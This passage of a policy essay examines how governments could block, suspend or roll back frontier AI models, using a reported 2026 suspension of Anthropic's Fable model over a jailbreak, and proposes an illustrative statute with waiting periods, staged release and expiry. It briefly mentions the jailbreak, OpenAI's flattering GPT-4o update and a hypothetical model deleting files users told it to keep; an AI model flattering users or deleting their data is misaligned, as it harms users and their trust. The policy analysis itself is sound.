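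Users lost access to the two newest models but kept the others, and an error message pointed them to Opus 4.8. Even so, a legal technology company called Legion sued the government on 23 June to have the order cancelled. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* quotes Legion's claim that each day without Fable disrupted its product and operations. Fable had been on sale for only three days when users lost access, so Legion had either come to depend on it very quickly or had a legal incentive to claim that it had.

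The two sides disagreed about what had happened. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version, as told by David Sacks. In that version, a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that could help make a working cyberweapon. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and repair its flaws, that the technique had found only minor, already known weaknesses, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. It also said the government had described the problem only orally and had shown it no written evidence.

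In late June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter with the government's help, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also agreed to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to develop a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, and to give federal authorities its frontier models before release (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

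A filter on one kind of request resolved the dispute. That is the second step on the Kill Switch Act's ladder, but the government had in effect gone straight to the last. If Anthropic's account is accurate, a narrower order could have dealt with the concern without taking the model away from anyone. If the government's is accurate, a short suspension while engineers built the filter is easier to defend. Outsiders cannot check which account is right because neither side has released enough evidence.

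### Why export law was a poor fit

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it confidentially and immediately require a single company to get a license for a particular export. It had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein says this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

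Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using a hosted model counts as an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export", but only if the company releases the technology itself. A Fable user receives answers but never sees the weights or the source code. The department had earlier classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and had said that potential access to technology is not by itself a release. The government could reply that users can partly copy a model by distilling its answers, but the same rules exclude compiled software from deemed exports even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

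The letter had other weaknesses. One of the rules it cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, yet the order covered every foreign national. A Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the export control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. In January 2026 the House had also passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

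Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, makes the case for the government, arguing that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology and are meant for things with both civilian and military uses, such as this model. Rozenshtein also considers the authority plausible, at least for the weights and perhaps for outputs that would help someone build a cyberweapon. Legion dropped its suit once access returned, so no court has ruled on the question.

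Even if the order was lawful, nationality was the wrong basis for restricting access. An American criminal can do as much harm with a jailbreak as a foreign one, so the order, had it worked as written, would have left much of the risk in place. It would also have locked out Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom the company may have needed to repair the safeguards.

### What the two companies asked for

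Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had proposed giving the government this kind of power. In his June essay, which Rozenshtein quotes, the government could "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors had found to present unacceptable risks. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Under Anthropic's framework from that month, the government would test frontier models and could block or reverse their deployment. In its statement on the Fable order, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

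OpenAI's framework from the same month leaves out the power to block a release. That protects developers from a mistaken veto and gives officials less to bargain with. But if testing revealed a serious danger and the developer disagreed, the regulator would have to persuade the developer, embarrass it publicly or wait for harm to occur.

The Fable episode weakens the case for leaving a blocking power out of legislation. Congress had given nobody the authority to block a model, but the administration still asked Anthropic to withdraw one, then turned to export law when the company refused. Without a blocking statute, a company can still be blocked, but it doesn't know in advance which law the government will use. A good statute would need to be the only route for such orders, since otherwise officials could return to export law whenever the statutory procedure was inconvenient.

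### Grounding an aircraft, withdrawing a drug

Regulators in other fields have long had emergency powers over products already in use. Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after China and the EU had done so. It cited new satellite data and wreckage evidence that suggested a common cause. Federal law lets the FAA issue emergency orders without prior notice, and companies can challenge them in a federal appeals court. Planes already in the air could finish their flights, and airlines could get permission to move empty aircraft to storage. The FAA lifted the order 20 months later, after Boeing changed the flight-control software and the agency approved new pilot training.

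After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the software, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Allowing officials to act before an accident doesn't guarantee that they will, but a power they may use only afterwards, like the one in the Kill Switch Act, legally requires them to wait.

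Drug regulators normally offer a manufacturer a hearing before they withdraw a drug's approval. In an emergency, the health secretary can suspend approval first and hold the hearing later. The secretary cannot delegate this power, which makes it hard to use casually. Joseph Califano used it in July 1977 to suspend approval of phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. He gave doctors up to 90 days to move patients to other treatments before the order took effect. A group of doctors challenged the suspension, but a federal court upheld it.

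An order to ground aircraft or recall pills takes time to carry out because they are scattered across the world, but officials can count them. Every plane has a serial number, and nobody can secretly fly one full of passengers. The developer of a hosted model can cut off every customer in an evening, but outsiders can't easily see whether the model is still running on internal servers. A hosted model can also be repaired much faster. A new filter for Fable took less than three weeks and didn't have to be installed separately for each customer.

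That speed makes a short suspension more attractive than it would be for a plane, but it also means that a mistaken order does its damage before anyone can correct it. Phenformin patients had weeks to find an alternative, while Fable's users had no time at all. For a danger that isn't immediate, a law could give customers a fixed transition period, as Califano did. For an immediate danger, it could use a test suited to the technology's speed, such as whether serious harm is likely before the ordinary procedure would finish.

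Borders also matter less for hosted models. The FAA's order applied to American airlines and American airspace, and other countries made their own decisions. The Commerce Department's letter removed Fable from countries whose governments had no say. The European power covers only the EU market, so a provider could in principle comply by blocking only EU customers.

### Political misuse

A government that can shut down a company's main product can use that threat to get other things it wants. The Fable export order looked suspicious partly because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. Anthropic was also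 preparing to go public, which gave it a strong reason to settle quickly, whatever the merits of the order.

This shows why a statute should require written reasons and apply the same test to every model with comparable capabilities, though it doesn't prove a political motive. Independent assessors could establish the technical facts before an official decides how to respond. The official could still decide badly, but would have to explain publicly why one company's model was too dangerous and a competitor's equally capable model was not. An expiry date would also help, because a government that wanted to keep up the pressure would have to justify the order again.

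### Free speech and prior restraint

A prior restraint stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards, and American courts are especially suspicious of it. The closest precedent also involved export law. In the 1990s the government required a license to publish encryption software, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued. An appeals panel ruled for him in 1999 because the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and did not provide for prompt review by a judge. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, the government then relaxed its rules, and the larger question stayed open.

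Developers would have a strong free-speech argument if officials blocked a model because of the opinions it expresses, but a weaker one if officials blocked it because it can hack into hospital computer systems. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court accepted that the government's concern about data collection was unrelated to what people said on the app. Mark and Scher similarly expect courts to permit the licensing of model releases if the procedure has enough safeguards.

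The Kill Switch Act is vulnerable on its safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court quickly and prove its case. Under the bill, the company has to sue, and the judges have no deadline. A safer version would require the government to ask a judge to confirm each order within, say, ten days.

### Due process and takings

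The Constitution sometimes allows the government to act without first holding a hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately, because the owner could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. The Kill Switch Act has the same five-day limit, but a petition counts as denied if the Secretary does not answer it, so the Secretary could ignore every petition. The Fable letter was worse, because Anthropic could hardly rebut a concern that the government had not explained in writing. If the evidence is classified, a law could let lawyers with security clearance see it, much as the new EU rules let outside counsel see a company's confidential documents.

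The Fifth Amendment also requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. A short suspension would probably not count as a taking. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, and a 19-day suspension is much shorter. A permanent ban on a model that cost a billion dollars to train would be a harder case, although the government usually owes nothing for stopping a dangerous use of property. Congress could still choose to compensate a company if a court later found an order baseless. This would discourage politically motivated orders, but it might also make officials hesitate in a real emergency, so capping the amount would be sensible.

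### Users who depend on the model

Shutting down a model can harm people who have done nothing wrong, and the Kill Switch Act addresses this only in part. The Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but the section on emergency orders doesn't repeat the duty. That section does require the company to tell users what is happening, but a notice is not enough for a hospital that learns at 10 p.m. that its scheduling software will stop.

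Officials could start with the milder corrections and exempt critical users for a limited time. The partial return of Mythos in June worked roughly this way, but only after two weeks. A law could require officials to list the exempt users in advance. Officials would also have to protect the shutdown controls, since an attacker who took them over could cut off every hospital at once. Blocking a model before release avoids most of these problems because nobody depends on it yet.

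### Open weights

Because nobody can recall published weights, critics see a shutdown duty as in effect a ban on open models. SB 1047 addressed this objection by excluding copies outside the developer's control. The Kill Switch Act has no such exclusion. It requires a company to be able to "shut down such technology" and directs the Secretary to consider how a company makes its weights available, so the effect on open models would depend on the Secretary's rules. A company that published a model and also sold access to it could break the law as soon as somebody else downloaded a copy.

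The bill would not cover many developers of open models, because it exempts non-commercial uses and companies with less than $500 million in revenue from the model. But a cloud company that earned that much by hosting someone else's open model could be covered, and it could shut down its own service without affecting anyone else's.

Congress could adopt California's exclusion, which would remove the threat to open models but also make the power useless against them. To work against an open model, an order would have to come before publication, as the EU's urgent power allows. Limiting such orders to models more dangerous than those people can already download would spare most open releases. The orders would still ban the rest, and supporters should defend them as a ban.

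## Putting the three tools in one statute

A power to block or withdraw models applies to one model at a time. A statute could instead set a waiting period for every frontier model, require developers to be able to undo each release, and expire after a few years. These three tools would affect one another.

### How the tools interact

A sunset clause lets a legislature correct a rule but not undo what developers did under it. Suppose a temporary law lets developers publish weights after a short test, and Congress learns two years later that the test missed a serious danger. Congress can tighten the law, but the published models remain in circulation. A three-year trial therefore suits a rule for hosted models better than a rule for open weights, because Congress needs the evidence on open weights before the first release.

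Strong reversibility can justify a looser rate limit. If a fault harms users at a steady rate, the total harm depends on the number of users multiplied by the days until the developer removes the faulty version. OpenAI removed its flattering GPT-4o update about four days after the rollout ended, and the rollback took one of those days. A six-hour rollback would have cut the four days to 3.25, so a regulator could have allowed 23% more users for the same exposure. Noticing the fault in one day instead of three, with the same one-day rollback, would have allowed twice as many users. A law that rewards fast rollbacks with a higher limit should therefore test detection too, for example by planting a harmless fault without telling the monitoring staff.

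Staged release also produces evidence for the renewal vote, such as the day on which testers or users found each serious fault. If testers found nearly all the faults in the first 40 days of a 90-day wait, Congress could shorten the wait. If most faults appeared only after a million people had the model, a longer wait would help little. This evidence will be limited because there are few frontier models. Five developers that each finish three models a year produce 30 in two years. Even if none of the 30 caused a disaster, the chance that any given model would cause one could still be almost 10%.

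### Permits that expire

When a permit expires, the developer has to show that it deserves another, whereas when a rule expires, its supporters have to get a new law passed. OpenAI's proposed framework would put the burden on the government, because the federal testing centre would have to evaluate each model before release and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that the centre had the staff and tools to keep up.

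If a company applies on time to renew a licence for a continuing activity, section 558(c) of title 5 of the US Code keeps the old licence valid until the agency decides. Under this rule, the Indian Point 2 nuclear reactor near New York ran for about five years after its original licence expired in 2013. An AI permit would work the same way unless Congress wrote an exception. The developer would still have to apply for renewal, but a slow agency could leave an outdated permit in force for longer than most models stay in use.

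The hardware metering that Aguirre proposes would remove that grace period. If each licence covered only a small amount of computing, the developer would have to renew almost continuously. The government could then stop a model without a court order, but a technical fault in the licensing system could cut off every hospital using the model. A safer rule would return customers to the last approved version when a permit expires, which is possible if the developer has kept that version working.

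A permit system also needs a published procedure, which was missing from the "de facto licensing regime" that LawAI saw in the June order against Claude Fable 5. If the law behind a permit expires, developers no longer need the permit, and the legislature has to act again to restore the requirement.

### What the AI proposals combine

None of the main American proposals combines a rate limit, a reversibility requirement and an end date for the whole system. Amodei's five principles for legislation include speed limits on self-improvement and, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), a government power to block unsafe models, but not an expiry date. Aguirre combines compute caps with licences whose requirements rise with a model's capability, but says only that officials should adjust the caps "as appropriate". The June draft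 of the Great American AI Act includes audits and a three-year term but no limit on speed.

The superintelligence ban from Sanders and Casar comes closer to a complete system. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that companies would need a federal charter to build advanced AI and approval for each release. A company that broke the ban could lose its charter and have to surrender its technology for destruction. According to Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill's pause on advanced development has no fixed end date and lasts until a new regulator is running and has established rules and a process for reviewing models.

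Congress may return to these questions soon. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the Democratic majority is likely to try to set limits on AI next year, but the slow pace of legislation and Trump's resistance could get in the way.

### An illustrative statute

The short statute below is an invention that serves only as an illustration.

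1. **Coverage.** The Act covers every model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
2. **Waiting period.** A developer must register a model when training ends. For the next 90 days it may use the model only for testing, security and safety research, while a government centre runs its own tests. Changing the weights restarts the 90 days.
3. **Staged access.** The developer may then serve 100,000 users for 30 days and 10 million for another 30, before opening the model to everyone. Before each increase, it must pass an unannounced drill by stopping the model within 30 minutes and restoring an approved earlier version within 24 hours. If it has to withdraw the model, the current stage starts again.
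4. **Open weights.** The developer may publish the weights after the waiting period if the centre finds the model no more dangerous than those people can already download. Otherwise it may only host the model.
5. **Term.** The Act expires three years after its duties begin unless Congress renews it. An independent evaluator reports to Congress and the public at month 24.

The compute threshold is the one in Anthropic's June framework, as Quartz (2026) reported it. The other numbers are guesses. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) advises legislators to start mostly with broad principles, such as a duty to be able to stop a model promptly, and to write more specific rules as they learn. It argues that regulators still know too little to prescribe good safety practices but can judge whether a company's own practices are adequate. This advice fits the drill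 times, which an agency could set and revise. But a waiting period needs a number from the start, because a duty to wait "long enough" would be very hard to enforce.

The month-24 report could check whether their assumptions still hold, including whether developers remain better than regulators at inventing safety practices. If regulators have caught up, Congress could turn some principles into rules when it renews the Act.

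There is also a case for starting with imperfect numbers. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that mature risk management could take decades of research, so companies should adopt rough safety commitments early and keep revising them, much as they do with their products. He suggests that critics look at how often a company revises its commitments and whether it resolves the open questions. A company can change its own policy in a week, but a statute would need an agency with the power to revise the numbers between renewals.

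### Two models under the Act

Suppose a company finishes a hosted model in month 10. On day 35, testers find a way around its cybersecurity filter. The company replaces the filter and the testers check the new one. The weights haven't changed, so the waiting period continues, and the first 100,000 users get access on day 90.

In a drill on day 110, the company stops the model in 12 minutes but needs 31 hours to restore the old version, because it has given the reserved chips to another project. The company passes a second drill on day 130, ten days after the earliest date it could have moved to 10 million users. On day 145, customers report that the model sometimes deletes files they told it to keep. The company restores the old version in 20 hours, repairs the file-handling tool and restarts the second stage on day 155. General release follows on day 185, about six months after training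 ended.

Without setbacks, the process takes 150 days, or about five months. Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, so a foreign developer might publish a comparable model before the American company could offer its own to everyone. Congress could shorten the process by letting models that pass the early tests begin the first stage during the waiting period.

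A second company finishes an open-weight model in the same month. The testing centre finds it better at cyberattacks than any model people can already download, so the company may release it in stages as a hosted service but can't publish its weights. The ban ends if another developer publishes an equally capable model. If the centre had found no extra danger, the company could have published the weights on day 90 without a rollback drill, since a rollback wouldn't affect copies people had already downloaded.

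In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi argues that a law can't both let anyone publish any open model and prevent catastrophic misuse, so legislators can't avoid banning some open releases. Under section 4 of the Act, each ban depends on a single finding that the testers make before publication.

### If Congress misses the renewal date

The evaluator reports on time in month 24, but Congress doesn't vote before month 36 ends. Users of the hosted model notice no change that day. However, the company no longer has to run drills or reserve chips for the old version, so a few weeks later a rollback may not work. Chemical companies were similarly free to drop their protections when the federal security programme lapsed.

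A newer hosted model is on day 40 of its waiting period. Its developer can now release it to everyone, although 50 days of testing remain. The company with the open-weight model publishes the weights the next morning.

If Congress renews the Act two months later, it can send the newer hosted model back to the first stage, though some customers may depend on it by then. It can't retrieve the published weights, so for the model they belong to, a two-month lapse does the same damage as a two-year one.

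The Act also weakens as its expiry date approaches. A model that finishes training in the last 90 days never goes through the full waiting period, and one that finishes in the last 150 days never completes the stages. Only models that finish in the first 31 of the 36 months go through both in full. Congress could add a sentence that keeps the Act in force for any model whose training ended before the expiry date, much as surveillance orders under Section 702 continue after the law authorizing them expires. If the sentence used the registration date instead, developers would try to register late.

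### Why a cap needs a schedule for ending

The Act has no compute cap. If Congress added one, letting it expire all at once would allow a sudden jump in the size of training runs, because developers could use the compute that had become available under the cap (a compute overhang). For example, if the cap were set at the compute available for the largest run, and that compute grew fivefold a year, developers would have 25 times as much as the cap allowed when it expired two years later.

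A schedule can close that gap gradually. The table gives compute as a multiple of the level when the cap began. After two years, the cap rises 25-fold a year.

| Years since the cap began | Available compute | Cap | Available compute divided by cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| 3 | 125 | 25 | 5 |
| 4 | 625 | 625 | 1 |

The gap shrinks fivefold each year, so it closes after two more years. In general, if available compute grows by a factor *a* each year, the cap stays fixed for *T* years and then rises by a factor *b* each year, the catch-up takes:

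*T* × ln *a* / (ln *b* − ln *a*)

If the cap rose only tenfold a year, catching up would take 4.6 years. If it rose fivefold a year, as fast as available compute, the gap would never close.

The increases have to come in small steps. A single 25-fold step at the start of the third year would allow the same jump as expiry. Monthly increases of about 31% compound to the same total over a year and give testers a chance to study the intermediate models. Permitted compute would still grow much faster during the catch-up than it would have without a cap, so safety researchers would be busiest at the end.

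The schedule also has to finish before the law expires. If a three-year law kept the cap fixed for two years, developers would still have five times the permitted compute when the law expired. At the same 25-fold pace, the cap could stay fixed for only 18 months, because catching up would take the other 18. Congress should write the schedule into the original statute, because it may miss a later deadline for adding one.

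World trade rules show how a phased schedule can go wrong. Between 1995 and 2005, governments removed their textile import quotas in four steps, but they left 49% of the trade until the last day and used the early steps mostly for products that had never been under quota. Chinese textile exports surged in 2005, and the EU and the United States negotiated new limits on them before the year ended.

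### Remedies for a missed renewal

Congress can decide in the original statute what happens if it later fails to act.

| Remedy | Effect on legislative control | Effect on investors' certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Short automatic extension | Congress gets more time, but feels less pressure to decide | Good for the length of the extension |
| Gradual phase-out | The rule weakens while Congress can still save part of it | High if the schedule is fixed |
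| Fallback rule | The first Congress chooses what binds later ones until they act | High if the fallback is clear and credible |
| Expiry only after the evaluation | Whoever controls the evaluator can influence the date | Low unless there is a final date |

Most federal education programmes have the first remedy. The US Code's *Contingent extension of programs* (2021) extends a programme by one fiscal year unless, before its last year begins, Congress has passed a law to extend or repeal it. Schools and officials therefore know a year ahead whether the extension applies. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2016 Extension of the Higher Education Act* explains that the rule covers both a programme's duration and its authorisation for funding.

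Congress can still disable the automatic extension. Congress (2005) did so when it prolonged a group of higher education programmes. It did so again in December 2015 for the Perkins student loan programme, according to a note in the US Code. That programme had received an automatic extra year and then lapsed for eleven weeks before Congress revived it. It closed to new loans in 2017. An automatic extension prevents an accidental lapse at the first deadline, but Congress can also miss the second.

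A phase-out works well for a waiting period. Under the illustrative Act, the wait could fall every three months, from 90 days to 60, then to 30, then to zero. A developer that held a model back for three months would shorten its wait by only 30 days, so it would have no reason to delay. A phase-out doesn't work for the ban on publishing dangerous weights, because publishing them once makes the model available to everyone.

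American farm law has a deliberately unpleasant fallback. When a temporary farm bill expires, price supports eventually revert to laws from 1938 and 1949, under which the government would have to buy milk at far above the market price. That prospect helped push Congress to extend an expired farm bill in January 2013. An AI law could likewise revert to something stricter than the temporary rules. This would give opponents of regulation a reason to negotiate, but a deadlocked Congress could keep an excessive limit in force for years. The congress.wiki summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) describes a Sanders bill that goes further and would stop the construction of large AI data centres until Congress passes safety, labour and environmental laws.

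State law is a milder fallback. According to Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants federal rules to serve mainly as a minimum, with states free to go further. State duties would then already be in force when a federal law lapsed. Developers would face different rules in different states, but would know them in advance. Zvi objects to the FRONTIER Act partly because it permanently blocks this fallback. If the federal official in charge of enforcement had no interest in the job, the states couldn't step in, and the protection would disappear even though the law hadn't expired.

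The fourth remedy ties expiry to the evaluation. The Act could end 12 months after the evaluator reports, so Congress would always have the evidence for a year before the Act expired. But officials who wanted to keep the Act could delay the report by leaving the evaluator without staff. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill gives a president who opposes it a reason to staff the new regulator quickly, because the pause can't end until the regulator is working. Investors can't plan around either end date, because both depend on hiring. A final date, such as month 48, would limit the delay.

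For the illustrative Act, a combination of remedies makes more sense than any single one. The whole Act could continue for six months after a missed renewal, and the waiting period could then shrink to zero over the next six months. The ban on publishing weights more dangerous than those already available should continue until Congress votes to end it, because it is the part of the Act where even a short lapse does permanent damage. Developers of open models would object that Congress might never vote, so the Act could guarantee a vote in both chambers soon after the evaluator reports.
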